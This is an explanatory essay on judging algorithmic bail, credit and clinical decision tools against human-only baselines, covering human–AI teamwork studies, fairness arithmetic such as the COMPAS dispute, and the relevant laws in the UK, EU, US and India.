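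The researchers then tested how such a skew affects people. They asked 226 online participants to sort 150 deferred photographs of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", without telling them whether their answers were right. One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth. Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the skewed groups. The overall effect of group was not statistically significant in their model, but there was a clear pattern within each class. Participants sorted smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when these made up 90% of the photographs, 72% when they made up half, and 79% when they made up 10%.

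The opposite happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss rare dangerous objects. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the skewed groups, the longer the run before a participant switched answers, the more likely the switch was to be wrong. That analysis was exploratory, and the participants were lay people looking at galaxies.

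Deferral can also make the mix of cases more balanced. If collapsed lungs were as rare in the test images as in the training images, they would make up about 12 to 16% of the deferred pile, a larger share than in the full set. A court therefore needs to measure its judges on the cases its own rule would defer. Pesenti and colleagues also propose warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven. A warning may not be enough, since Lin and colleagues' participants kept overestimating violent rearrest despite being told how rare it was.

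### Tired reviewers

Most deferral methods assume that a person is as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models accuracy as rising during a short warm-up and then falling as the person handles more cases. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% early in the session and drops to 85% once the person has decided 37.5% of the session's cases. It then falls towards 70%. The paper's program counts the cases the person has decided and uses that count when assigning the next one. In simulations, it was more accurate than methods that ignore tiredness.

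The researchers assumed these curves without measuring any reviewers, so the simulations show what a court could gain if its judges tired in this way. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical, but one case cannot show that tiredness was the cause. The galaxy participants' measured accuracy was no lower at the end of their 150 images than at the beginning. But they worked for one short session, and the loan officers in Chen and colleagues' study seemed to make worse decisions at busy times.

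Deferral could make reviewers more or less tired, because it gives them fewer cases but removes the easy ones. An organisation can check by recording the order in which each reviewer decides cases and comparing early decisions with late ones. The comparison is fair only if the hard cases are not all left until the afternoon.

### Less effort when the advice is good

A person who receives good advice has less reason to check it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this with a recruiter who can either accept a machine's rating of a candidate or make the effort to check carefully and get the answer right. Suppose checking is worth the effort only when the rating has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The recruiter will then check a candidate whom the machine rates 85% likely to be good, and will be right. If a better machine rates the same candidate 92% likely to be good,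 the recruiter will accept the rating and be wrong 8% of the time. Better advice can therefore produce worse decisions, though the model assumes that careful checking never fails.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so the right answers were known. Recruiters received either no advice or advice from a tool of known accuracy. They practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The table gives Dell'Acqua's estimates.

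| Advice | Accuracy of the tool alone | Accuracy of recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker tool | about 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Stronger tool | about 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect tool | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

The popular summary that good AI makes people lazy overstates these results. Recruiters with the stronger tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool, while the weaker tool made people take more time. The two tools' users differed in accuracy by one point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The weaker tool's advantage was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence (p of about 0.05).

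The gap between the recruiters and the stronger tool is much larger: on its own, the tool would pass a human-only bar by almost 13 percentage points. When a recruiter made the final decision, accuracy was about ten points lower than under full automation, which erased most of that advantage. Adding a person can therefore reduce accuracy substantially even when nobody intends to weaken the tool. The recruiters had no private information that might have justified their overrides, though a good judge or loan officer might.

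### Recommendations that shift the blame

Advice can also change the consequences a person faces for a mistake. The best evidence comes from bail hearings in Kentucky, where judges already had access to each defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high). From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant. They could reject it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

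Albright analysed about 131,000 of these cases. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a starting point of 31%, and did not rise in the same way among high-risk ones. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright looked at defendants on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk:

1. After the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it.
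2. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, because judges treated the two risk levels differently and more of the people above the cutoff had felony convictions.
3. The difference, 6.2 points, is the estimated effect of the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff got this kind of release, so the increase is about 40%.

However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the cutoff.

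Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. The data are consistent with this but do not show it directly. The recommendation was part of a state law, so some judges may have followed it because they thought they should.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, examine what happens when going against a recommendation makes a mistake worse for the person deciding. Suppose a judge thinks wrongly detaining someone is half as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, and so should detain anyone whose risk is above 33%. If the machine recommends detention and the judge would suffer twice as much for releasing someone who reoffends, the judge's cutoff falls to 20%. A defendant might then say something at the hearing that convinces the judge the risk is only 25%.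 The judge should release this person but will follow the machine's recommendation and detain them, despite what the judge learned at the hearing.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose recommending detention less often, or giving no recommendation when the machine's prediction is uncertain, so that the judge decides without the added fear of blame. This is a theoretical result, which they do not test on real judges. An organisation applying the human-only bar should test the exact screen or report that people will see, because two tools with identical predictions can produce different decisions if one adds a recommendation.

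### Advice that nobody uses

The opposite problem is that people ignore the machine. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The defenders had expressed strong interest, and in a test the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure any effect on sentencing.

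Interviews suggested several reasons. The lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would help. Some distrusted it because it lacked information they had, even though its predictions were better than theirs. Ethical questions about its design also reduced trust.

Pennsylvania's judges seem to have reacted similarly to a tool for assessing risk at sentencing. In interviews with 23 judges and other officials, *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". The judges' own accounts may understate any influence the tool had.

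If people ignore advice completely, their performance should stay at the human-only baseline, and the organisation gains nothing from the software it paid for. Accuracy figures alone would not show that people ignored the advice, because accuracy can also stay at the baseline when people read the advice and rightly reject it. Records of how often people open the report, and how often they change a provisional decision after reading it, would help distinguish these cases.

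### Is a team better than its better half?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known review of experiments comparing people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured differences in standard deviations so that it could combine results from different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

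Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier work in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read studies of people working with generative AI. They included 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, though a second AI system largely agreed with the first.

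The 2024 review is closer to the situation of a court or bank than the update is, because the update excludes experiments with simple predictive models, which most bail tools and many credit scores use. Results also varied widely within both reviews. The loan evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* did better with the algorithm than either did alone, so a negative average does not rule out that a particular person and algorithm will do better together.

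A person with advice will therefore often pass a human-only bar, but will also often do worse than full automation would have. An organisation that compares advised people only with people working alone will not see when full automation would have done better.

Some of the poor teamwork may come from how researchers run experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 review. A typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 tasks, and only 10 studies gave any participants feedback on whether their decisions were right. Without this feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.17. With it, they did better by 0.12. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was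 tentative.

The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice. Teams with explanations and feedback were ahead by 0.30, though this estimate was uncertain, and teams with explanations alone were behind by 0.31. Berger and colleagues infer that people need feedback to learn when to trust an explanation. They acknowledge that the studies differed in other ways, and no study in the review varied feedback at random. Judges and loan officers work in conditions more like those in the studies without feedback, because they learn the outcomes late or not at all.

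### Testing people with good and bad advice

An average over all cases can hide how people perform when the AI is wrong. Joint Activity Testing therefore measures people's performance separately for cases where the AI does well, moderately or badly. Its developers describe the method in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

In their largest example, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted probability of an emergency, with notes pointing out relevant vital signs, or with both. Good performance meant more concern for the emergencies and less for the others. When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53 to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did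 96 to 120% worse. On this measure, 100% worse means participants no longer distinguished emergencies from other patients, and more than 100% worse means they tended to worry about the wrong ones.

Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have suggested that they would make a good team, because nurses alone easily handled cases that the algorithm got wrong. When they saw the algorithm's misleading predictions, they got those cases wrong too. The predictions seemed to change how the nurses assessed the patient. Follow-up analyses suggested that they had not become careless or handed over the decision. This is a different problem from the reduced effort in Dell'Acqua's model, and paying people more to concentrate might not solve it.

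A rough calculation shows how an average could hide this. Suppose every prediction is either very good and improves performance by 60%, or very misleading and reduces it by 108%. Average performance then improves as long as fewer than about 36% of predictions are misleading. If 10% of a hospital's predictions were misleading, it would see a large average gain even though its nurses missed patients they would have recognised without help.

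The developers admit that the method is slow and expensive and needs considerable expertise. It also needs some adjustment for bail and credit. An emergency in intensive care has already been recorded, but if a defendant with a 10% risk reoffends, that does not prove the prediction was wrong. A court could instead include cases in which the machine was given an incorrect criminal record or lacks an important fact, and see whether judges notice.

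### When the baseline itself falls

People who stop making a decision unaided may get worse at it. Dell'Acqua notes that handing too much to a machine can erode skill, citing research on how surgeons learn to operate with robots. Dell'Acqua's own experiment, an hour spent on 44 job applications, is too short to show whether this happens. Vaccaro and colleagues say the pooled estimates in *AutoAnalysis* do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

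Loss of skill would lower the human-only bar. Suppose judges deciding alone are 78% accurate and a tool is 77% accurate, so the court rejects full automation and gives judges the tool as advice. Three years later, the same judges are 75% accurate without it. The tool now passes the bar, although it has not improved. The court should compare the tool with both the original figure and the new one, because the new one partly reflects the tool's effect on the judges.

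Unaided performance can fall even if no one has lost skill, since the cases may have become harder or experienced judges may have retired. Testing the same judges on a fixed set of old cases before the tool is launched and again each year would help to separate these explanations, as long as the judges do not remember the cases. Comparing them with judges who never used the tool would help more. A loss of skill matters most if the organisation expects people to take over when the tool fails.

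### Checks before and after launch

An organisation can look for all of these changes with three checks.

Before launch, the organisation tests the whole arrangement by randomly assigning cases to people alone, the machine alone and the arrangement it intends to use, with the real screen, workload and mix of deferred cases. It reports results separately for cases where the machine is right and cases where it has bad information. This check can fail because people take more care when they know they are being tested, and because a short trial cannot reveal boredom or loss of skill and may miss rare failures. The developers of Joint Activity Testing warn that fixing each fault as it appears does not make a system safe, since no test finds every fault and a repair can create new ones. They recommend helping people recognise and recover from failures they have not seen before.

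Where this is lawful and ethical, the organisation can keep assigning a random share of cases, say 5%, to people working without the machine. This is easiest to defend while nobody knows which method is better, as when Dane County withheld its tool's report from a random half of cases. If good evidence shows that one method harms fewer people, assigning someone to the other is much harder to justify.

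The share also has to be large enough. If a court hears 10,000 cases a year and keeps 5% for judges alone, it has 500 cases to compare with the rest. If 15% of those end in release and a new crime, the margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points. The court could therefore miss a smaller but important change, and halving the margin would take four times as many cases. The sample can also mislead if judges decide these cases unusually carefully or carry over habits they learned from the tool, because it then no longer measures how people performed before the tool arrived.

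**The court should decide in advance what result would end the deployment.** For example, it could suspend the tool if decisions made with it do clearly more harm than those of judges alone, with the relative weight of each type of error fixed before launch. Setting the limit early makes a bad result harder to explain away. The most serious errors should have a separate limit.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the months are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46%, so the organisation needs a stricter limit for each check. But a court that counts new crimes over two years will learn of a failure long after it begins. Override rates, time spent per case and the mix of deferred cases change sooner and can prompt an early investigation, although none of them shows by itself that decisions have become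 worse.

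## Checking who bears the errors and what the law requires

A machine can make as many errors as judges do but make them about different people. Suppose 350 harmless defendants from each of two neighbourhoods come before a court. Judges wrongly detain 70 from each neighbourhood, while a machine wrongly detains 100 from the first and 40 from the second. Both make 140 false positives, so the machine meets a human-only bar based on total errors, even though harmless defendants from the first neighbourhood are 43% more likely to be jailed than under the judges.

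### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known example concerns race. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they faced new charges within two years. COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but the types of error differed. Among people who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk label.

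Northpointe (now called equivant), the company that made COMPAS, replied that its labels meant the same thing for both groups. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. A similar standard, calibration within each group, requires the predicted risks to be correct for Black and white defendants separately.

Both sides' numbers were correct. Suppose a tool rates every defendant in two groups of 1,000 as having either a 20% or a 70% risk, and the court detains everyone rated 70%. The ratings are accurate in both groups, which differ only in how many people are at each level.

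| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People at 70% risk (detained) | 600 | 200 |
| Detained people who would have reoffended | 420 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| False positive rate | 180 of 500 (36%) | 60 of 700 (9%) |
| False negative rate | 80 of 500 (16%) | 160 of 300 (53%) |
| Accuracy | 74% | 78% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, yet a harmless member of Group A is four times as likely to be detained as a harmless member of Group B. To bring Group A's false positive rate down to Group B's, the court would have to release about 457 of the 600 people at 70% risk, of whom about 320 would reoffend. It would also have to detain people in Group B while releasing people in Group A with the same risk.

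The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) expressed the conflict in a formula. If p is a group's base rate, PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, as measured by new charges. Putting each group's base rate, PPV and false negative rate into the formula gives false positive rates of about 45% and 24%, which are ProPublica's figures. If both groups had had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35%, the false positive rates would still have been about 46% and 28%. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. If a score is calibrated within each group, the average score for reoffenders and the average score for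 non-reoffenders cannot both be equal across groups unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

These results hold for any predictor, including a judge. In the main version of Dressel and Farid's experiment, online participants were not told the defendants' race. Their false positive rate was about 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. The rates for COMPAS on the same defendants were about 40% and 25%. A court that rejected COMPAS because of its unequal false positive rates would therefore not necessarily get equal rates from people, and it would need to measure the rates of both COMPAS and people for each group.

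The formula does not show whether the base rates are fair. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, point out that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups, and that a tool trained on rearrests can reinforce bias. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a tool can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how much crime the first group commits. The formula also may not explain the whole gap. Angwin and colleagues found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than white defendants with a similar age, sex, criminal history and later record. Other facts that COMPAS uses might account for this, but the company did not publish how it calculates the scores.

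A court that cannot equalise every measure across groups could require that the machine make no group worse off than it is under the judges. This avoids choosing between calibration and equal error rates, but it allows any disparities the judges already produce to continue.

### A lender that misjudged risk by group

Unequal treatment does not always favor the group one would expect. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans made in 2019 through an American online platform that approves and prices loans without human involvement. It compared the lender's annual return on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should be about equally profitable, and a group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much.

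Comparing default rates would be a worse test. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose default risk is below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the second group will default more often, even though the lender applied the same rule to both.

Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3 to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Loans to Black borrowers and men were therefore relatively cheap for their risk, while loans to women were relatively expensive. The lender did not intend this, since it aimed for higher returns on loans to Black borrowers and men than on most others.

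The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same inputs, which excluded race and gender. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. Adding race and gender corrected both errors. Approvals would then have fallen by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and risen by 1.5 points for women.

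Adding race and gender to the model barely changed its overall accuracy. The area under the ROC curve was 0.665 without them and 0.667 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A lender that compared its model with loan officers on this measure alone would learn almost nothing about whether the model overcharged women.

The correction would also be illegal. American fair-lending law prohibits "disparate treatment", which includes using race or gender to set a price. It has also prohibited "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking practice produces unequal results that differences in creditworthiness do not justify. A model that ignores gender can overcharge women, but adding gender to the model to prevent this would be disparate treatment.

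The audit has two main limits. The researchers had to infer race and gender statistically, largely from borrowers' names, because lenders are not allowed to collect this information for such loans. The test also covers only the price of loans, so it would miss a lender that refused good applicants from one group but charged fair prices to those it approved.

### When the machine passes on uncertain cases

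Deferring uncertain cases can widen the gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose a machine is right about 90 of 100 people in a majority group and 70 of 100 in a minority group, and it defers the 15 people in each group about whom it is least confident. Those cases include 8 of its 10 mistakes in the majority group but only 4 of its 30 in the minority group, because it was more confident about the other 26. Overall accuracy rises from 80% on all cases to 84% on the cases it keeps, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 28, and accuracy for the minority group falls from 70% to 69%.

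*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested models on five image and text datasets and found that accuracy fell in some groups as the models declined to answer more often. Models trained to be about equally accurate for all groups before deferring anything avoided this. None of the datasets concerned bail or credit, but any organisation can easily count the confident mistakes in each group before it sets a deferral rule.

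### Equally good models that disagree

Several models may pass the same bar and still classify the same person differently. Singh and Castillo studied this with data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Prison staff consider its ratings when they evaluate inmates for parole or a change in prison conditions. The data covered about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019, and defined a recidivist as someone who received a new prison sentence and entered prison to serve it within five years.

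The researchers built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. Two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time.

Models with similar accuracy can agree much less than this. If r of K models are wrong about somebody, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread evenly over everybody and least when all the models misjudge the same people. If each of the 78 models were wrong about 35% of people, a typical pair could agree on as few as 54% of people. The Catalan models agreed much more often because they mostly made the same mistakes. Earlier research on other data, including the COMPAS records, often found more disagreement.

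Still, for about 30% of inmates, the prediction depended on which model the prison chose. Most of these inmates were close to the cutoff. A human-only bar can't help the prison choose between the models, because they would all pass or fail it together.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest score that any of the models produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. The table compares this policy with their basic model and with the version of RisCanvi now in use.

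| | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Basic model | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score of 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Only 29% of these people reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been 71% accurate, almost the same as RisCanvi. Per 1,000 people, the lowest-score policy produces about 108 fewer false positives and 41 more false negatives than the basic model. The policy is therefore better if a false positive is more than about 0.38 times as bad as a false negative, which is also the ratio that Philadelphia's probation officials chose.

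Much of this change may come from leniency alone. Taking the lowest of many scores has a similar effect to raising the cutoff, and adding models can only lower the scores further. A prison could also become more lenient with a single model by raising the cutoff. The distinctive benefit of using many models is that nobody receives a high rating when an equally good model would have given them a low one.

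Judges also disagree, and in New York a defendant's freedom depended partly on which judge was working that day. A single model removes this luck, but it applies one disputable standard to everyone.

### The same refusal everywhere

That uniformity matters most to people who can try again. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy applicants each apply to the same five lenders, and each lender refuses 200 of them. The number refused by all five depends on how much the lenders' mistakes overlap.

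| How the lenders decide | Good applicants refused by each lender | Refused by all five |
|---|---|---|
| All use the same model and cutoff | 200 | 200 |
| Loan officers who tend to doubt the same applicants | 200 | about 16 |
| Loan officers whose mistakes are unrelated | 200 | fewer than 1 |

In the middle row, 200 of the applicants have something unusual in their files, and each officer has a 60% chance of refusing any one of them, compared with 10% for each of the other 800. This is more realistic than the bottom row, because officers read the same files and may share the same prejudices. All three rows have the same error rates, so comparing a lender's model with its own staff would not reveal the difference between them.

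The total number of refusals is also the same. With a shared model, 200 people are refused five times each, and nobody else is refused. But most people need only one loan, so a fifth refusal does much more harm than a first. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue on similar grounds in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision becomes a serious moral problem when an algorithm repeats it widely enough to exclude somebody from a whole area of opportunity.

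Lenders could reduce the overlap by using different models, but the Catalan results suggest this would help only some people. When 78 models with different weights give the same answer in nearly 70% of cases, most people whom one model misjudges will do no better with the next. A reviewer who can obtain new facts offers a more independent second chance. In bail, too, a person arrested several times may appear before several judges, but the same tool will give them a similar score each time unless their recorded facts change.

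### A human standard for cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to making human performance a legal test, with its standard of the careful and competent driver. That standard describes how people ought to drive, while a human-only baseline is an average that includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers. A car could therefore be safer than the measured average and still not meet the Act's standard.

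The law requires more than meeting the standard. The government's safety principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without self-driving vehicles, and each vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally before it can be authorised.

A human-only baseline suits driving better than it suits bail or credit. Crashes are visible, so regulators can count them for both human and automated drivers. A court cannot count the false positives among the people it detains, because it does not see what they would have done if released. A refused borrower or a detained defendant may also be entitled to a reason and a chance to answer it, which an error rate does not provide.

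Britain has no equivalent test for automated decisions about credit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant decisions to be fully automated if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The limits are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A lender has to provide the same safeguards however its model compares with its staff, so it could comply even if the model was worse.

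### European rules on credit and reoffending

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Passing the human-only bar does not create another exception. It might help a lender argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but the lender would still have to show more than that the system outperforms people.

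The Court of Justice of the European Union broadened the rule in December 2023. A lender had refused credit to a woman after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score implies. Criminal justice comes under a separate directive, which also prohibits fully automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and provides for human intervention.

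Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A system that breaks this rule is illegal however accurate it is. The act does not prohibit tools that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The act classes most systems for scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, when the assessment doesn't rely solely on profiling. Developers must make these systems accurate enough, manage their risks, document how they work and design them for human oversight. Comparing a system with people could help only with the accuracy requirement.

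These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for both kinds of system. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so a bank could keep an old credit model outside these rules for years by avoiding such changes. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

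Developers also lack detailed technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards has appeared, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

The amended European act allows organisations that use or develop high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A European lender might therefore be able to test for bias using data on ethnicity, which the American researchers in the fintech audit had to infer from names.

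### American rules

In the United States, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Applicants who are refused are entitled to the specific, main reasons, and telling them only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. This requirement would still apply to a lender that could prove its model was better than human loan officers.

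Predictive accuracy matters more in disparate-impact claims. According to Coots and colleagues, once a borrower shows that a practice produces a statistically significant disparity, the lender must justify the practice, and courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification. A lender could defend a model by showing that it measures creditworthiness well, but comparing it with the lender's former staff would not by itself show that. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop recognising disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

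The leading American judgment on risk scores in criminal courts is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin judge's use of COMPAS at sentencing, partly because the company would not disclose how it calculated his score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use but ruled that judges could not use the score to decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and that they must explain what other factors support the sentence. The report given to the judge must also include warnings that the method is secret, that scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about how such tools score minority defendants, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

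A good local comparison with judges would help with the last of these warnings, but the court still could not let COMPAS decide. Meeting the human-only baseline therefore could not justify full automation. The judgment concerns sentencing in one state, and courts elsewhere may set different conditions, including for bail.

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train the staff who use it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Evidence that a system outperforms human staff could help justify using it, but the agency would still have to take these steps. The memorandum could cover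 a federal prison's tool for predicting reoffending, but it does not bind state courts, which hear most bail cases, or private lenders.

### India's proposed ban

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* would ban AI risk scoring "for any purpose in Court processes", however well it performed against a human-only baseline. The draft specifically mentions flight risk, recidivism and bail. It defines risk scoring as using AI to give someone a number or category that estimates the probability of future behaviour. Another clause would ban using AI to predict or infer the future conduct of accused people, parties, witnesses or lawyers.

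No authority could relax these bans. They would rule out advice and deferral as well as full automation, so courts could not use even a tool that made far fewer mistakes than judges. The Supreme Court's AI committee published the draft in June 2026 and took comments until 15 July. In November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft.

The draft creates a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption and lists permitted uses such as transcription, translation and legal research. Its bans reflect a principle that human judges must keep authority over questions of law, fact and justice.

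Under that principle, Indian judges would still have to estimate whether a defendant will flee, but without a tool that might do it better. Nobody knows whether a machine would predict as well in India as in the New York simulation, and the ban would make it harder to find out.

### Can accuracy justify the decision?

Some critics think accuracy is the wrong basis for such decisions. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine software that uses machine learning to predict people's futures and uses the predictions to make decisions about them. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems, including COMPAS, and applied seven objections to each. They conclude that the objections apply to all eight and are hard to remove by redesigning the systems.

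Wang and colleagues mainly object that an accurate prediction is not enough to decide what to do. A model may correctly predict that a defendant will miss court without showing whether jail, a lift to the courthouse or a text message would be the best response. They also object that the recorded outcome often differs from the one that matters, that training data may not match the people the system will judge, and that social outcomes are hard to predict. Systems may also work worse for some groups, leave people without a proper way to contest decisions, and encourage people to change their behaviour merely to get a better score. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anybody uses it.

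Judges and loan officers also make predictions, and theirs share many of these faults. A judge who detains someone for fear of a new crime cannot know, any more than a program can, whether that person would commit one. Judges rarely learn whether they were right, and they are unlikely to know more than the police do about crimes that lead to no arrest. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both lay people and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. Borrowers can also try to impress a loan officer. If these faults make prediction illegitimate, they count against human prediction too.

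The reply works well against the objections about poor data and limited predictability, but less well against some others. Underwriters adapted when the pandemic began, but automated systems did not. A defendant can answer a judge's question and a lawyer can challenge the judge's reasoning, although a very short hearing leaves little time for either. A judge can also consider several aims at once, whereas a model usually has one target. These advantages depend on how people do the job, so an organisation can check whether its own staff have them.

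The reply does not answer at all the objection that prediction does not determine action, because that objection applies to people and machines alike. In an interview in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (Hendrix, 2026), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, describes helping to build a model that predicted which properties in Memphis needed investment. The city did not have the money to repair or demolish them, so better predictions could not help much. Green now argues for judging an algorithm by its real-world effects instead of its accuracy or fairness scores.

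Green applies the same reasoning to the COMPAS dispute in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022). The conflict between calibration and equal error rates is severe because groups have different base rates and a high score can lead to jail. Courts cannot change the mathematics, but they can make a high score less harmful, for example by offering support instead of detention, and governments can reduce the inequalities behind the base rates. Such reforms may take years, however, and judges must decide whom to release in the meantime.

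Sometimes an alternative is available immediately. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) tested a clearer summons form and text-message reminders in New York City, which reduced missed court dates by 13 to 21% among people summoned for low-level offences. The corresponding reduction for the machine in the New York bail simulation was up to 24.7%. The percentages are not directly comparable because the two groups of defendants were different, and a court could use both methods. But the reminders required no predictions about anyone, and researchers would not have found this option by comparing only judges with a machine.
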